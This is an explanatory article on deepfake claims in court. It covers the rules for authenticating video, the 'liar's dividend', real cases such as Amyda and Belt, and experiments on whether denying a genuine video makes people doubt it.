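# How jurors respond to claims that video evidence might be AI-generated

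## What it means to dispute a video as AI-generated

A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with artificial intelligence to show something that did not happen. In a court case, a deepfake claim is one party's assertion that a piece of evidence is a deepfake. Jurors usually have no direct way to tell whether the claim is true. Lawyers have written about the problem since 2018, when free software had begun to let ordinary people make convincing fakes. Video is important in criminal courts, and by some estimates it plays a part in about 80 percent of crimes.

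In a hypothetical robbery trial, the prosecutor wants to play a video from a camera above a shop counter. It shows a man whose face looks like the defendant's threatening the clerk with a knife and emptying the till. The shop's manager copied the file from the recorder the morning after the robbery. The defendant says he was at home that night, and his lawyer says the video may be a deepfake.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

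The judge decides whether the video is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. If the judge admits it, the jurors decide how much weight to give it, and they may give it none.

Before the prosecutor can play the video, she must authenticate it, which means showing that it is a recording of this robbery, as she claims. In federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* (2011), whose wording still applies, requires her to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the video is genuine. The jury would make that finding, so the judge asks whether a reasonable juror who heard the prosecutor's evidence could conclude that the video is real.

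This division comes from Rule 104(b), which covers evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. The drafters' example, quoted in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (Berman 2026), is a letter offered as a person's admission, which proves nothing unless that person wrote or authorized it. Likewise, a video of a robbery proves nothing about the robbery if someone fabricated it. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the judge decides only whether the jury could reasonably find that the fact is more likely true than not. In August 2026, federal rulemakers published a rewording of Rule 104(b) with the phrase "could reasonably find", which they say sets the same standard.

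A judge can admit a video without thinking it is probably genuine. *Deepfakes in Court*, a University of Chicago Legal Forum article on how judges should handle such disputes, repeats a description of the threshold as "slightly better than a coin toss", but the actual threshold is lower. Suppose the judge listens to the manager describe the recorder, watches the clip, and puts the chance that it is genuine at 40 percent. Under Rule 901(a), the video still comes in if a juror who believed the manager could reasonably put the chance above 50 percent. It would stay out if the prosecutor had to persuade the judge, as parties must on most other preliminary questions under Rule 104(a). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, calls the Rule 901(a) standard "a low standard of admissibility".

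It takes very little testimony to authenticate a video. A witness can say that it fairly and accurately shows what happened. As Pfefferkorn (2020) explains in *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom*, the witness need not have filmed the video or even been there, since someone who knows the people and places on screen may know enough to authenticate it. For automatic cameras, some courts accept a "silent witness" theory, under which the prosecutor needs no eyewitness and can rely on the ordinary working of the device, though many of these courts also want proof that nobody altered the recording. Deepfakes make testimony from people who know the defendant less reliable, because they may honestly identify his face and voice in a video of something he never did.

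Courts have considered stricter rules for authenticating images and recordings. In 2010 a California appeals court rejected a photograph from MySpace because the prosecution had called neither a witness to the scene nor an expert who could say that the picture was not a fake. Another California appeals court rejected that approach in 2015. In 2019 a Colorado court reasoned that although people can always falsify recordings, this does not justify strict rules for cases in which nobody plausibly claims alteration. The Advisory Committee has drafted a stricter test for disputed items and is holding it in reserve.

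Under Rule 403, a judge may also exclude a video that jurors could find genuine if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the video's value as proof. *Deepfakes in Court* urges judges to seriously consider excluding disputed recordings on this ground, because jurors may be unable to put a vivid fake out of their minds. But the test favors admission, and a clear video of the crime charged has about as much value as proof as any exhibit can have.

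So the shop video will very probably reach the jury, and the defence lawyer who failed to persuade the judge may try again with the jurors. Because the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, the lawyer only has to leave the jurors with such a doubt, not convince them that the video is fake.

### Kinds of dispute

People use the word deepfake loosely, and a dispute over the shop video could be about several quite different things.

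The video might be a fabrication presented as real. For example, an enemy of the defendant might use AI to put the defendant's face on another man's body and send the clip to the police, and the prosecutor might then play it in good faith. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case, a federal indictment in Texas that rested on audiovisual material an informant had fabricated, though nobody has established that the informant used AI.

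The defence may also call a video fake when it is a genuine recording of what happened. The lawyer may know the video is real, or may sincerely believe a client who is lying. Guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council, summarized in Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), treats fakes offered as real and real evidence called fake as separate risks. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) makes the same distinction and uses the term "deepfake defense" for the tactic of calling damaging footage fake.

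Real footage that somebody has enhanced with AI is harder to classify. Suppose the shop's camera recorded the robber's face as a blur of a few dozen pixels. A detective sharpens the clip with AI software, which adds a plausible nose and jaw that the camera never captured. The video still shows a real robbery, but the robber may not have looked like that. Whether the result is a deepfake depends on whether the added detail is false.

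Footage can also be genuine but come from another event. For example, a clip might show the defendant grabbing money from the same counter three weeks earlier, in a quarrel over change, after somebody has given the file the date of the robbery. Software that looks for traces of AI would correctly find none. The critic Susan Sontag, whom Pfefferkorn quotes, likewise counted a photograph with a false caption as a fake.

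Last, a party may show a video openly made with AI, such as a labelled animation of the robbery that the prosecutor generated from the clerk's account. Everyone knows where it came from, so the argument is about whether it is accurate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules draws a similar distinction, treating acknowledged AI output as a question of reliability and hidden deepfakes as a question of authenticity.

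The worry about wrongful acquittals concerns real videos that a party calls fake. But jurors cannot tell whether a disputed video is one of these, because a lawyer whose client is lying and a lawyer whose client has been framed will both say that it may be a deepfake.

### The liar's dividend

In their 2019 article *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security*, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit a person gains by falsely calling real evidence fake. In the passage that Pfefferkorn quotes, wrongdoers try to escape accountability by "denouncing authentic video and audio as deep fakes", a tactic that works better as the public learns more about the threat. It requires no software or skill, and even sensible public warnings about deepfakes add to the doubt it relies on.

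By definition, the liar's dividend requires that the evidence be real, so an innocent defendant who correctly calls a fabricated video fake does not receive it. The false claim must also help the liar. If nobody believes him, there is no dividend, so whether it exists in a given setting has to be tested.

Jurors might also become suspicious without a lawyer's prompting. Pfefferkorn raised the possibility of a "reverse CSI effect". The original CSI effect, named after the television series, is jurors' supposed habit of expecting high-tech forensic evidence in routine cases. In the reverse version, jurors who know that software for checking videos exists would give a video little weight unless the prosecutor had checked it with such software. The shop video could then lose force only because no expert had analysed it.

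### How researchers test jurors' reactions

The effect of a deepfake claim is hard to measure in real trials because a court normally tries a case only once, with or without the claim, and jurors deliberate in private and ordinarily give no reasons. Researchers therefore run mock-jury studies. They recruit people, preferably those who would qualify for jury service, and randomly assign them to versions of a simulated case that differ in one respect. These mock jurors read or watch the case and then judge it as a jury would.

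In the robbery example, every mock juror would see the same video and read the same testimony, but a randomly chosen half would also read that the defence lawyer had called the video a deepfake. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference in verdicts too large to be chance must come from the claim. If 70 of 100 mock jurors convict without the claim and 60 of 100 convict with it, the estimated effect is ten percentage points. With groups that small, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Studies need several hundred people in each group to measure an effect of that size reliably.

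Researchers often ask mock jurors for ratings as well as a verdict, such as how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the video is genuine and that the defendant is guilty. A mock juror whose estimate of guilt falls from 95 to 85 after hearing that the video might be AI-generated has reacted to the claim but may still convict. These studies are limited in what they can show about real trials because nobody goes to prison, the whole case may take 15 minutes, and many studies leave out the deliberation in which a juror with doubts would discuss them with the others.

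### The argument in six steps

The fear that false deepfake claims will let guilty people go free combines several predictions, each depending on the one before, though people tend to state it as a single prediction.

1. Parties call real videos fake. The robbery defendant has an obvious motive, since the video may be the strongest evidence against him. How often parties do it is another matter, and in May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules still knew of few examples of courts having to deal with possible deepfakes.
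2. The claim reaches the jury. A judge can stop it on the way. The Committee points out that Rule 403 already allows judges to exclude general evidence about how easy faking is, and that they may cut off lawyers who argue without any basis in the record.
3. The claim makes jurors doubt the video. They may instead take it for the sort of thing a cornered defendant would say.
4. Doubt about the video lowers their judgment of guilt. This depends on what else the prosecutor has. If the clerk picked the defendant out of a line-up and the police found the shop's cash bag in his car, a juror could set the video aside and be just as sure.
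5. The drop is large enough to change verdicts. A fall from 95 to 85 may change nothing, while a fall of the same size could matter a great deal in a close case.
6. Experts and instructions do not undo the effect. The prosecutor can call a specialist to defend the video, and the judge can tell jurors not to speculate. If either works, the damage is temporary.

The argument holds only if all six of these steps hold, so it can be unlikely even if each step sounds likely. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time.

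False claims that a video is AI-generated can also do harm without influencing jurors. Pfefferkorn imagines a police-brutality suit in which a bystander's phone video supports the plaintiff, and the officers' lawyers call it a deepfake. The plaintiff cannot afford an expert, so the plaintiff's lawyer withdraws the genuine video. The officers benefit from the false claim before the trial starts, and a study of verdicts would not detect this.

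Other commentators fear the opposite, that jurors will believe fakes. If the defendant's enemy fabricated the shop video, an innocent man may go to prison because of it. *Deepfakes in Court* adds the concern that a fake may go on influencing jurors even after they accept that it is probably fake. Remedies for one problem can worsen the other, since advice to distrust video protects the man who was framed but also helps the man who really did rob the shop. The two fears are also hard to reconcile as predictions about people. If viewers go on relying on a video after a trustworthy source has told them it is fake, a defence lawyer with an interest in the outcome should find it hard to persuade them to disregard a real one.

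There is some evidence that people make both mistakes. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. They did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training gave no advantage. They too readily accepted fake images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as fabricated. The second error is the relevant one for the shop video, and it favours the defence. But participants judged separate items, whereas a juror in the robbery trial would also hear from the clerk, the manager and the lawyers on both sides.

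## What has happened in real trials

Lawyers tell courts that real recordings might be deepfakes, but few federal judges have encountered this argument. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules commissioned a survey of federal judges, and more than 900 replied after it went out in January 2026. According to Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026), which summarizes a talk Pfefferkorn gave at Stanford, 98 percent had never had a deepfake challenge in their courts. Fifteen judges had, and five of them thought rule changes were worth considering.

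Those figures count judges, so they don't give a rate per trial, and a judge who met a challenge may not know whether it was justified. The survey also left out state courts, which try the great majority of American criminal cases and would probably try a robbery like the one at the shop. Still, if false deepfake claims were already a routine defence tactic, more than 15 federal judges should have noticed. Pfefferkorn thinks the fabricated exhibits people predicted have mostly not appeared, but that parties now try to exploit the liar's dividend. She says courts have rejected unsupported claims.

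### Recordings that a party called fake

In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa case, the claim that a video might be AI-generated failed. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothes and her own body, and she recognized the tattoo on the abuser's hand as Max Amyda's. The police never recovered the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history. So the prosecutor had no witness who could say where the file came from, and no eyewitness to the abuse, since the victim had been asleep.

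Brown (2026) recounts in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the defence asked the judge before trial to exclude the video on two grounds. The first was that nobody who had seen the events, or who knew how the recording was made, could vouch for it. The second was the best-evidence rule, which normally requires a party who wants to prove what a recording shows to produce the original, but allows a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Amyda's lawyer argued that there was such a question because AI can now produce convincing fakes, and pointed to well-publicized examples.

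The judge admitted the video and the jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse. In October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction, unanimously according to the appellate blog On Brief. The justices held that the woman's detailed identification of the room, her body and the hand was enough for a jury to find the video genuine. On the second ground, they accepted that AI fabrication is a growing risk but held that speculation did not raise a genuine question, because the defence had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

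The justices did not decide that the video was real, because the authentication standard did not require them to. The woman's testimony is strong evidence of where the video was recorded and who the victim was, but weaker evidence that nobody had altered the hand, the part of the picture that identified Amyda. To frame him that way, someone would have needed footage of her asleep in her own room and good pictures of his tattoo, which is far-fetched but not impossible. An expert who found signs of editing around the hand, or a witness who knew of somebody with access to both the footage and the pictures, would have given the court evidence to weigh.

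The rulings in *Amyda* also settled only whether jurors could see the video, not whether the defense lawyer could argue to them that it might be a deepfake. Brown does not report whether the lawyer did so. The jurors who convicted him may have heard that argument and not believed it, or they may never have heard deepfakes mentioned.

The lawsuit over Walter Huang's death never reached a jury. Huang died in California in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. His family sued and wanted to question Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about recorded statements he had made on the system's abilities, including remarks at a 2016 conference. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, arguing that Musk, like other famous people, is a frequent target of deepfakes, but they identified nothing wrong with the recordings.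 In 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, strongly rejected the argument because it would let any famous person disown their public statements. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled in April 2024, just before the trial was due to start.

Guy Reffitt, by contrast, did face a jury, in March 2022, as the first person to stand trial over the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. His lawyer suggested that the recordings against him could be deepfakes, but the jury convicted him on all five counts. The prosecutors had plenty of evidence besides any one clip, including recordings Reffitt had made of himself and testimony from his son and a fellow member of his militia group. A juror who rejected half of the recordings would still have had an easy decision, so the verdict is poor evidence of how a deepfake claim would affect a closer case.

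In each of these three disputes, the party raising the possibility of a deepfake relied on the technology's existence and offered no evidence about the recording itself. This approach has usually failed to keep recordings out of evidence, but there is hardly any record of whether it makes jurors doubt them.

### Belt, where jurors did hear the attack

Jurors certainly heard a challenge to a video in *United States v. Belt*, a federal murder case in South Dakota, though the challenge had nothing to do with AI. In May 2023, a night of drinking on the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation turned into a brawl, and someone ran over Elijah Morrison with a car. He died soon afterwards. Morrison's aunt, Sybil Lone Eagle, lived two houses away and had a home security camera facing the scene. An FBI agent downloaded the footage from an app on her phone later that day.

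The footage was a series of clips separated by gaps, some under half a minute and one over 22 minutes. The camera recorded a beating beside a dark sedan and a voice shouting to run someone over. It missed the killing because a gap of almost five minutes followed the last clip of the assault, and the car had gone by the next clip. Lone Eagle had died before the trial, so nobody could explain the gaps.

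Prosecutors charged Bailey Belt and his mother, Theodora. The defence said the real driver was Morrison's sister Sara, and Bailey Belt suggested that Lone Eagle, who was also Sara's aunt, might have deleted clips to protect her. The trial judge admitted the footage anyway. He told the jurors to decide whether the gaps reduced its weight, and he let the defence lawyers argue in closing that the jury should not rely on it. The jury convicted both defendants of second-degree murder, and they received sentences of 22 and 27 years, according to Favro in *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes*.

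An appeals court upheld the convictions in May 2026 by two votes to one. Judge Grasz (2026) wrote for the majority in *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* and relied mainly on other evidence that independently supported what the footage showed. Theodora drove a dark sedan, which had Morrison's blood on it. Witnesses recognized voices on the recording, a police officer had seen the same fire that was burning in the footage, and the time stamps matched everyone's account of the night. The gaps in the footage fell at apparently random points when nothing was happening, and a person tampering with it to delete incriminating clips would have no reason to remove those.

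Judge Jane Kelly dissented. No witness had named the make of the camera or the app, or known whether the camera recorded continuously or only when something moved, so nobody could say whether a user could delete clips. Lone Eagle was also related to everyone present that night except the Belts. Earlier decisions had treated gaps as a question of weight, but Kelly read those cases as involving silences or mumbled passages, whereas here whole stretches of video were missing.

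The camera's maker could probably have supplied the fact that the two sides were arguing about. If the camera was motion-triggered, gaps would be expected when nothing was happening. The gap during which a car drove over a man is harder to explain that way, though a camera two houses away might well have missed it or stopped recording too soon.

The judge allowed the possibility of tampering to reach the jury, so the case meets the requirement of step 2. The jury still convicted, but this doesn't show that jurors disregard attacks on video, because a claim that someone deleted clips gives them no reason to disbelieve the clips that remain. The jurors could have accepted everything the defence said about the gaps and still convicted on the blood, on a smudge above the steering wheel containing DNA from both Bailey Belt and Morrison, and on the testimony of Morrison's young nephew, who said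 he saw the Belts run Morrison over, though his account was not always consistent. A juror who accepts a deepfake claim, by contrast, must set aside the video itself. Favro presents *Belt* as an illustration of the liar's dividend, but nobody has shown that the defendants' accusation was false, and it did not help them.

In July 2026 the full Eighth Circuit declined to rehear *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, and Judge Ralph Erickson raised deepfakes in his dissent. He wrote that since at least 2017 people have been able to alter video in ways that are hard to detect, and that courts should therefore be stricter about the groundwork for admitting it. In a footnote he mentioned a forthcoming film in which an AI-generated Val Kilmer plays a role the late actor never filmed. Nobody in *Belt* had alleged that AI made any of the footage. General knowledge about deepfakes had helped persuade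 an experienced judge to want more proof for an ordinary security video, which is close to what Pfefferkorn feared jurors might do without any prompting from a lawyer. Only Judge Kelly voted with Erickson.

### Fakes that a party offered as real

The best-known case of the opposite kind is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil suit. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted a video that appeared to show a witness giving testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face hardly moved, that the footage had odd cuts and that the witness's mannerisms seemed to repeat. She concluded that the video was an AI-generated imitation of a real person and dismissed the case in September 2025, so no jury saw the video.

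Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, call the Mendones case one of the first in which a court caught a deepfake that a party had offered as genuine. But they point out that the video was primitive and did not look much like the witness. Heaton's organization, CivAI, remade it with a popular consumer AI tool and got a far more plausible result. Kolakowski's clues, such as the frozen face, came from the weaknesses of an old tool, and a judge relying on them today would miss most fakes.

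So far the people caught offering fakes have mostly been litigants without lawyers. Neither Heaton and colleagues nor Pfefferkorn know of a confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence as real. Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers have too much to lose, because their duty of candour to the court forbids them from offering evidence they know to be false. This explanation is plausible, but the duty does not stop a lawyer from playing a fake they believe is real.

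An accusation can also do harm well before a trial. In Florida, a woman spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages that made it look as though she had broken a protective order. Prosecutors dropped the charges eight months later. She said nobody had verified the messages.

An Arizona case from autumn 2026 involved a video openly made with AI. A man was killed in 2021, and after his killer was convicted of manslaughter, the victim's family used AI to make a video in which he appeared to speak. They showed it at the killer's sentencing. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* describes it as probably a first in American courts. An appeals court threw out the sentence because, as Brown explains, the judge had relied on the AI depiction. The jury had already reached its verdict, so the video cannot have influenced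 it. The case still shows that an AI video can do harm even when it is labeled, since a trained judge gave weight to one he knew was artificial. He may have taken it as an expression of the family's feelings rather than a record of events, in which case it did not mislead him about the facts.

### When the state must prove that a video is fake

In September 2026, New Hampshire tried Jaxen Cole, a social media personality known for motorcycle stunts, on two felony counts of fraudulent use of deepfakes, the state's first prosecution of the kind. The prosecutor needed the jurors to believe that the video was fake, whereas the prosecutor in the shop robbery needs them to believe that it is real. The jury found Cole not guilty (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*, The Laconia Daily Sun).

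The New Hampshire statute, passed in 2024, makes it a felony to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, defame or extort that person, or to cause other financial or reputational harm. The prosecutor therefore had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the material was a deepfake, that Cole had knowingly made it or passed it on, and that he had meant to cause one of the listed harms.

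*New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) links the acquittal to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated when fakes look almost like real footage. That may be right, but a not guilty verdict covers the whole charge, and jurors do not say which part they found unproved. They might have been sure that the material was fake but unsure who made it, or they might have thought that Cole was joking. Without an account from the jurors, the acquittal is not evidence that people struggle to recognize deepfakes.

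The prosecutor needs the video to be real in the robbery trial, but needs it to be fake in a trial like Cole's. Because the prosecutor has the burden of proof, a juror who cannot tell whether the video is real has a reason to acquit in either trial. Better fakes therefore help defendants in both kinds of trial if they make jurors unsure, but not if jurors simply believe what they see.

### Why verdicts are weak evidence about jurors

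Appeal decisions reveal little about how often false deepfake claims lead to wrongful acquittals, because the prosecution in American criminal cases cannot appeal an acquittal. If the robbery defendant falsely called the shop video a deepfake and the jury let him go, no higher court would review the trial, and there would probably be no written opinion. *Amyda* and *Belt* led to opinions because the juries convicted. A collection of appeal rulings would therefore contain failed deepfake claims and almost no successful ones, even if the tactic worked half the time. News reports cover some of the missing trials, but only those that interest journalists.

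Pretrial rulings are a little easier to track, since prosecutors can often appeal an order excluding a video before the trial begins. If judges had repeatedly excluded real recordings as possible deepfakes, appeals of those rulings should have appeared by now. Pfefferkorn's account of courts rejecting unsupported claims suggests that judges have not been doing this.

Appeal judges also describe the evidence from the side of the party that won. The majority in *Belt* said that it recited the facts in the light most favourable to the verdict, which is the normal practice, so the prosecution's case probably looks tidier in the opinion than it did in the courtroom. The judges consider whether the trial judge was entitled to admit the video and, if not, whether the mistake mattered, but they don't examine what the jurors made of it. Judge Kelly thought the mistake did matter in *Belt*, because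 the jury watched the footage, several witnesses discussed it and the prosecutors kept returning to it in their closing argument. It is reasonable to infer from this that the video influenced the jurors, but it doesn't prove that it did.

Even a complete list of verdicts would be weak evidence of how deepfake claims affect juries if the list were short. Suppose that juries shown a clear, genuine video convict 90 percent of the time, and that a false deepfake claim lowers this to 80 percent, doubling the number of guilty people who go free. Now suppose that jurors heard such a claim in three trials and convicted in all three. That would happen about 51 percent of the time with the effect (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and about 73 percent of the time without it, so three convictions should make us only slightly less worried. Real cases are even weaker evidence, because they differ in the strength of the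 other evidence and because lawyers may resort to deepfake claims in trials they already expect to lose.

Many disputes end without a verdict. Tesla settled, and most criminal defendants in the United States plead guilty. A defence lawyer who threatens to call the video a deepfake might get a better plea bargain from a nervous prosecutor. The claim would then have worked without any juror hearing it, as in Pfefferkorn's police-brutality example.

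Kolakowski caught a bad fake, but nobody knows how many good ones have gone undetected, in her court or any other. The 98 percent of federal judges who reported no deepfake challenge could not have reported a fake that nobody challenged. Even when a defendant does object, a conviction does not prove that he was lying. If someone had framed the man in the shop video, and his lawyer had said so without being able to prove it, the judge could have admitted the video, the jury could have convicted him, and an appeals court could have found the objection speculative, leaving a case that would look much like Amyda's in the law reports.

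## Whether denying a real video makes people doubt it

Researchers can test step 3 of the argument, that claiming a real video is a deepfake makes people doubt it, without waiting for trials. They show people genuine footage of someone behaving badly, vary what that person says afterwards, and compare viewers' reactions. Most have used politicians, because embarrassing footage of them is plentiful.

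### Politicians who called their own words fake

*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarizes the largest project of this kind, five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive, for example about race or gender. About 3,500 participants watched a clip of roughly ten seconds. The others read the same words.

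Some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read a denial the researchers had written in the politician's name. In one version, which they call "informational uncertainty", the politician appealed to general confusion: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the other, "oppositional rallying", the politician blamed opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

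The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response in the two experiments that included video. A gain of 0.2 would make an average participant more supportive than about 58 percent of the people who saw no denial.

| Denial | Text, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Feb 2021 | Video, Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
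| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

Denials worked against text. In 2021, they lowered the share of readers who said they would not support the politician from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Denials mostly failed against video, though they may have had a small effect. The 2021 video groups had about 420 people each, and an experiment of that size would miss a true gain of 0.1 standard deviations more than half the time.

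The one case in which a denial worked against video is hard to interpret. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent, which might have made the claim more believable. But the second experiment ran just after the 2022 US elections, when voters may have been more willing to blame the other party, and it used a different survey company. If awareness of deepfakes were the whole explanation, the appeal to general confusion should also have become more effective, but it did not.

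Support is also an imperfect measure of doubt, since a voter can believe a scandal and still like a politician who fights back. The researchers asked whether participants believed the story, and the denials made no significant difference in either of these experiments, but "the story" could mean the scandal or the politician's version of it. In another experiment they asked whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. Everyone in that experiment had read text, so nobody who watched a video answered the clearer question.

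All of these data predate consumer products that generate realistic video from a typed sentence. In May 2024 Schiff and colleagues described claims that a video is a deepfake as "currently less believable" than attacks on text, and suggested that such claims might work better as people became more familiar with fakes.

### A German experiment with a much larger effect

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that calling a real video a deepfake worked well. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians, a Texas Republican or a Connecticut Democrat, slurring and pausing while speaking. Participants imagined seeing the clip on social media alongside an allegation that the politician was drunk. The researchers then gave half of them an invented statement calling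 the video a deepfake and the other half an invented apology.

Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated the video from 1 (not technically manipulated) to 7 (technically manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Average rating | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, Connecticut politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
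| Manipulation, Texas video | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Manipulation, Connecticut video | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, roughly four times the largest gain in support in the table of American results. The gap in perceived manipulation is about 0.7. After the deepfake claim, viewers of the Texas video leaned towards thinking it was fake, while viewers of the Connecticut video were undecided.

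Oddly, people who had just read the Texas politician's apology were also undecided about the video, at 4.09, even though they had not read a denial. Anyone who took the apology seriously had no reason to suspect the footage. The question may have raised doubts because it included a definition of deepfakes. Slurred speech may also look like tampering, because slowing a clip down can make a sober speaker sound drunk.

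Grohmann and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the politicians' gain came from doubt about the video. The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points, but only about a sixth of that (0.20 points) came from suspicion that the video was manipulated. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned the statements but could not randomly assign suspicion. Some people may have warmed to the politician first and come to doubt the video as a result.

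### Silence or an apology

The American video experiments compared people who read a denial with people who read nothing. The comparison group in the German experiment read an apology, which admits the conduct and so implies that the video is real.

Suppose viewers who hear no response to a video are 80 percent sure it is real. Suppose also that an apology raises that to 98 percent, since hardly anyone apologizes for something in a fake, and that a deepfake claim has no effect. An experiment comparing the claim with the apology would show an 18-point gap in belief, all of it caused by the apology.

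The American researchers ran one text experiment that included an apology, and its results on belief fit this account. Claiming misinformation lowered belief in the scandal by 0.33 standard deviations compared with apologizing. Compared with silence, it lowered belief by about 0.15 in the experiment with the clearer question, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed. But the claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with an apology, less than it typically did compared with silence, so apologizing for an offensive remark may have won some sympathy.

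Apologizing for being drunk at work probably does a politician more harm than apologizing for the remarks in the American clips. Those clips showed exactly what the politicians had said, so an apology added no new facts. The German clips showed slurred speech, which illness or exhaustion could also cause, and the apology confirmed that the politician had been drunk. Much of the 1.22-point gap therefore likely reflects the damage done by confessing.

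Grohmann and colleagues compared denial with an apology because, before deepfakes, denying what a video plainly showed was not a realistic option. Their experiment therefore tests whether lying works better for a politician than owning up. It can't measure how much doubt the lie creates, and they suggest adding a group that sees no response.

An earlier Dutch experiment did have such a group. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 people a genuine video of European Union politician Frans Timmermans promoting EU climate policy. Some then read a fabricated fact-check saying the makers had used AI to fake his words. Others read a milder fabricated fact-check saying the video contained inaccurate claims, and the rest read nothing.

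Both fact-checks made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. In a small pretest, the video's average credibility rating was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and 3.78 with the one calling it a deepfake. The main result is noisy, because two groups that had received identical treatment at that point also differed significantly. Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, but both lowered the video's credibility by about the same amount. So an accusation can lower trust in a video even when people don't much believe the accusation, and it need not mention AI. Support for the climate policy did not change.

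This is the best evidence of the three for step 3, since nobody apologized and the researchers asked about the video itself. But the accusation came from what looked like an independent fact-checker, whereas a defendant who calls the shop video a deepfake is not independent.

The comparison group is probably the main reason the German and American results differ, but there are others. About half of the American clips were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have met before. Familiarity with the scandals alone can't explain the difference, since denials of the same scandals worked against text, but having seen the actual footage might. The German participants didn't know the politicians and couldn't vote for them. They were also a small, young group, and by 2024 they had heard much more about deepfakes than Americans had in 2021. Jurors will seldom have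 seen the shop video before, which makes them more like the German participants, unless the footage has been widely shown on the news.

### Whether people trust the video or the denial

Schiff and colleagues had predicted that denials would work less well against video, on the idea that seeing is believing. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, discuss the reasoning behind this, known as the realism heuristic, which is that people trust video more than words because it more closely resembles direct experience. On this view, jurors should still believe the shop video after the defendant denies it, because they feel that they have watched the robbery.

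Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, holds instead that people accept what they are told unless something in the message, its source or the surroundings triggers suspicion. The theory makes no exception for video. If years of news about deepfakes have made people wary of footage, a claim that a video is fake may be enough to make them stop believing it.

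Grohmann and colleagues think that their participants believed the politician's statement by default, and that the video gave them too little reason to suspect a lie. But the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. A viewer can't believe both a video and a denial of it, so the theory makes a prediction only if we know which one will arouse suspicion. Viewers might suspect the video because they are generally aware of fakes, or the denial because the speaker has an obvious motive to lie. That motive is much plainer in a man on trial for robbery than in a fact-checker.

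More recent work suggests that viewers' trust in video has weakened, at least when someone raises the question of whether it is real. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults short silent videos of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half were real and half were made with generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time and, unlike people in earlier studies, had almost no bias towards answering "human-made". Together, these results imply that they called more than a third of the real videos AI-generated.

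A lawyer who tells jurors that a shop's security video may be a deepfake puts them in a position something like that of participants in a detection study, though those participants knew the task and saw as many fakes as real clips. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that people trying to judge whether a video was fake moved their eyes differently from people who were simply watching, and looked for anomalies that would confirm what they already suspected. Jurors may do the same with security footage, where blocky compression and skipped frames could pass for anomalies.

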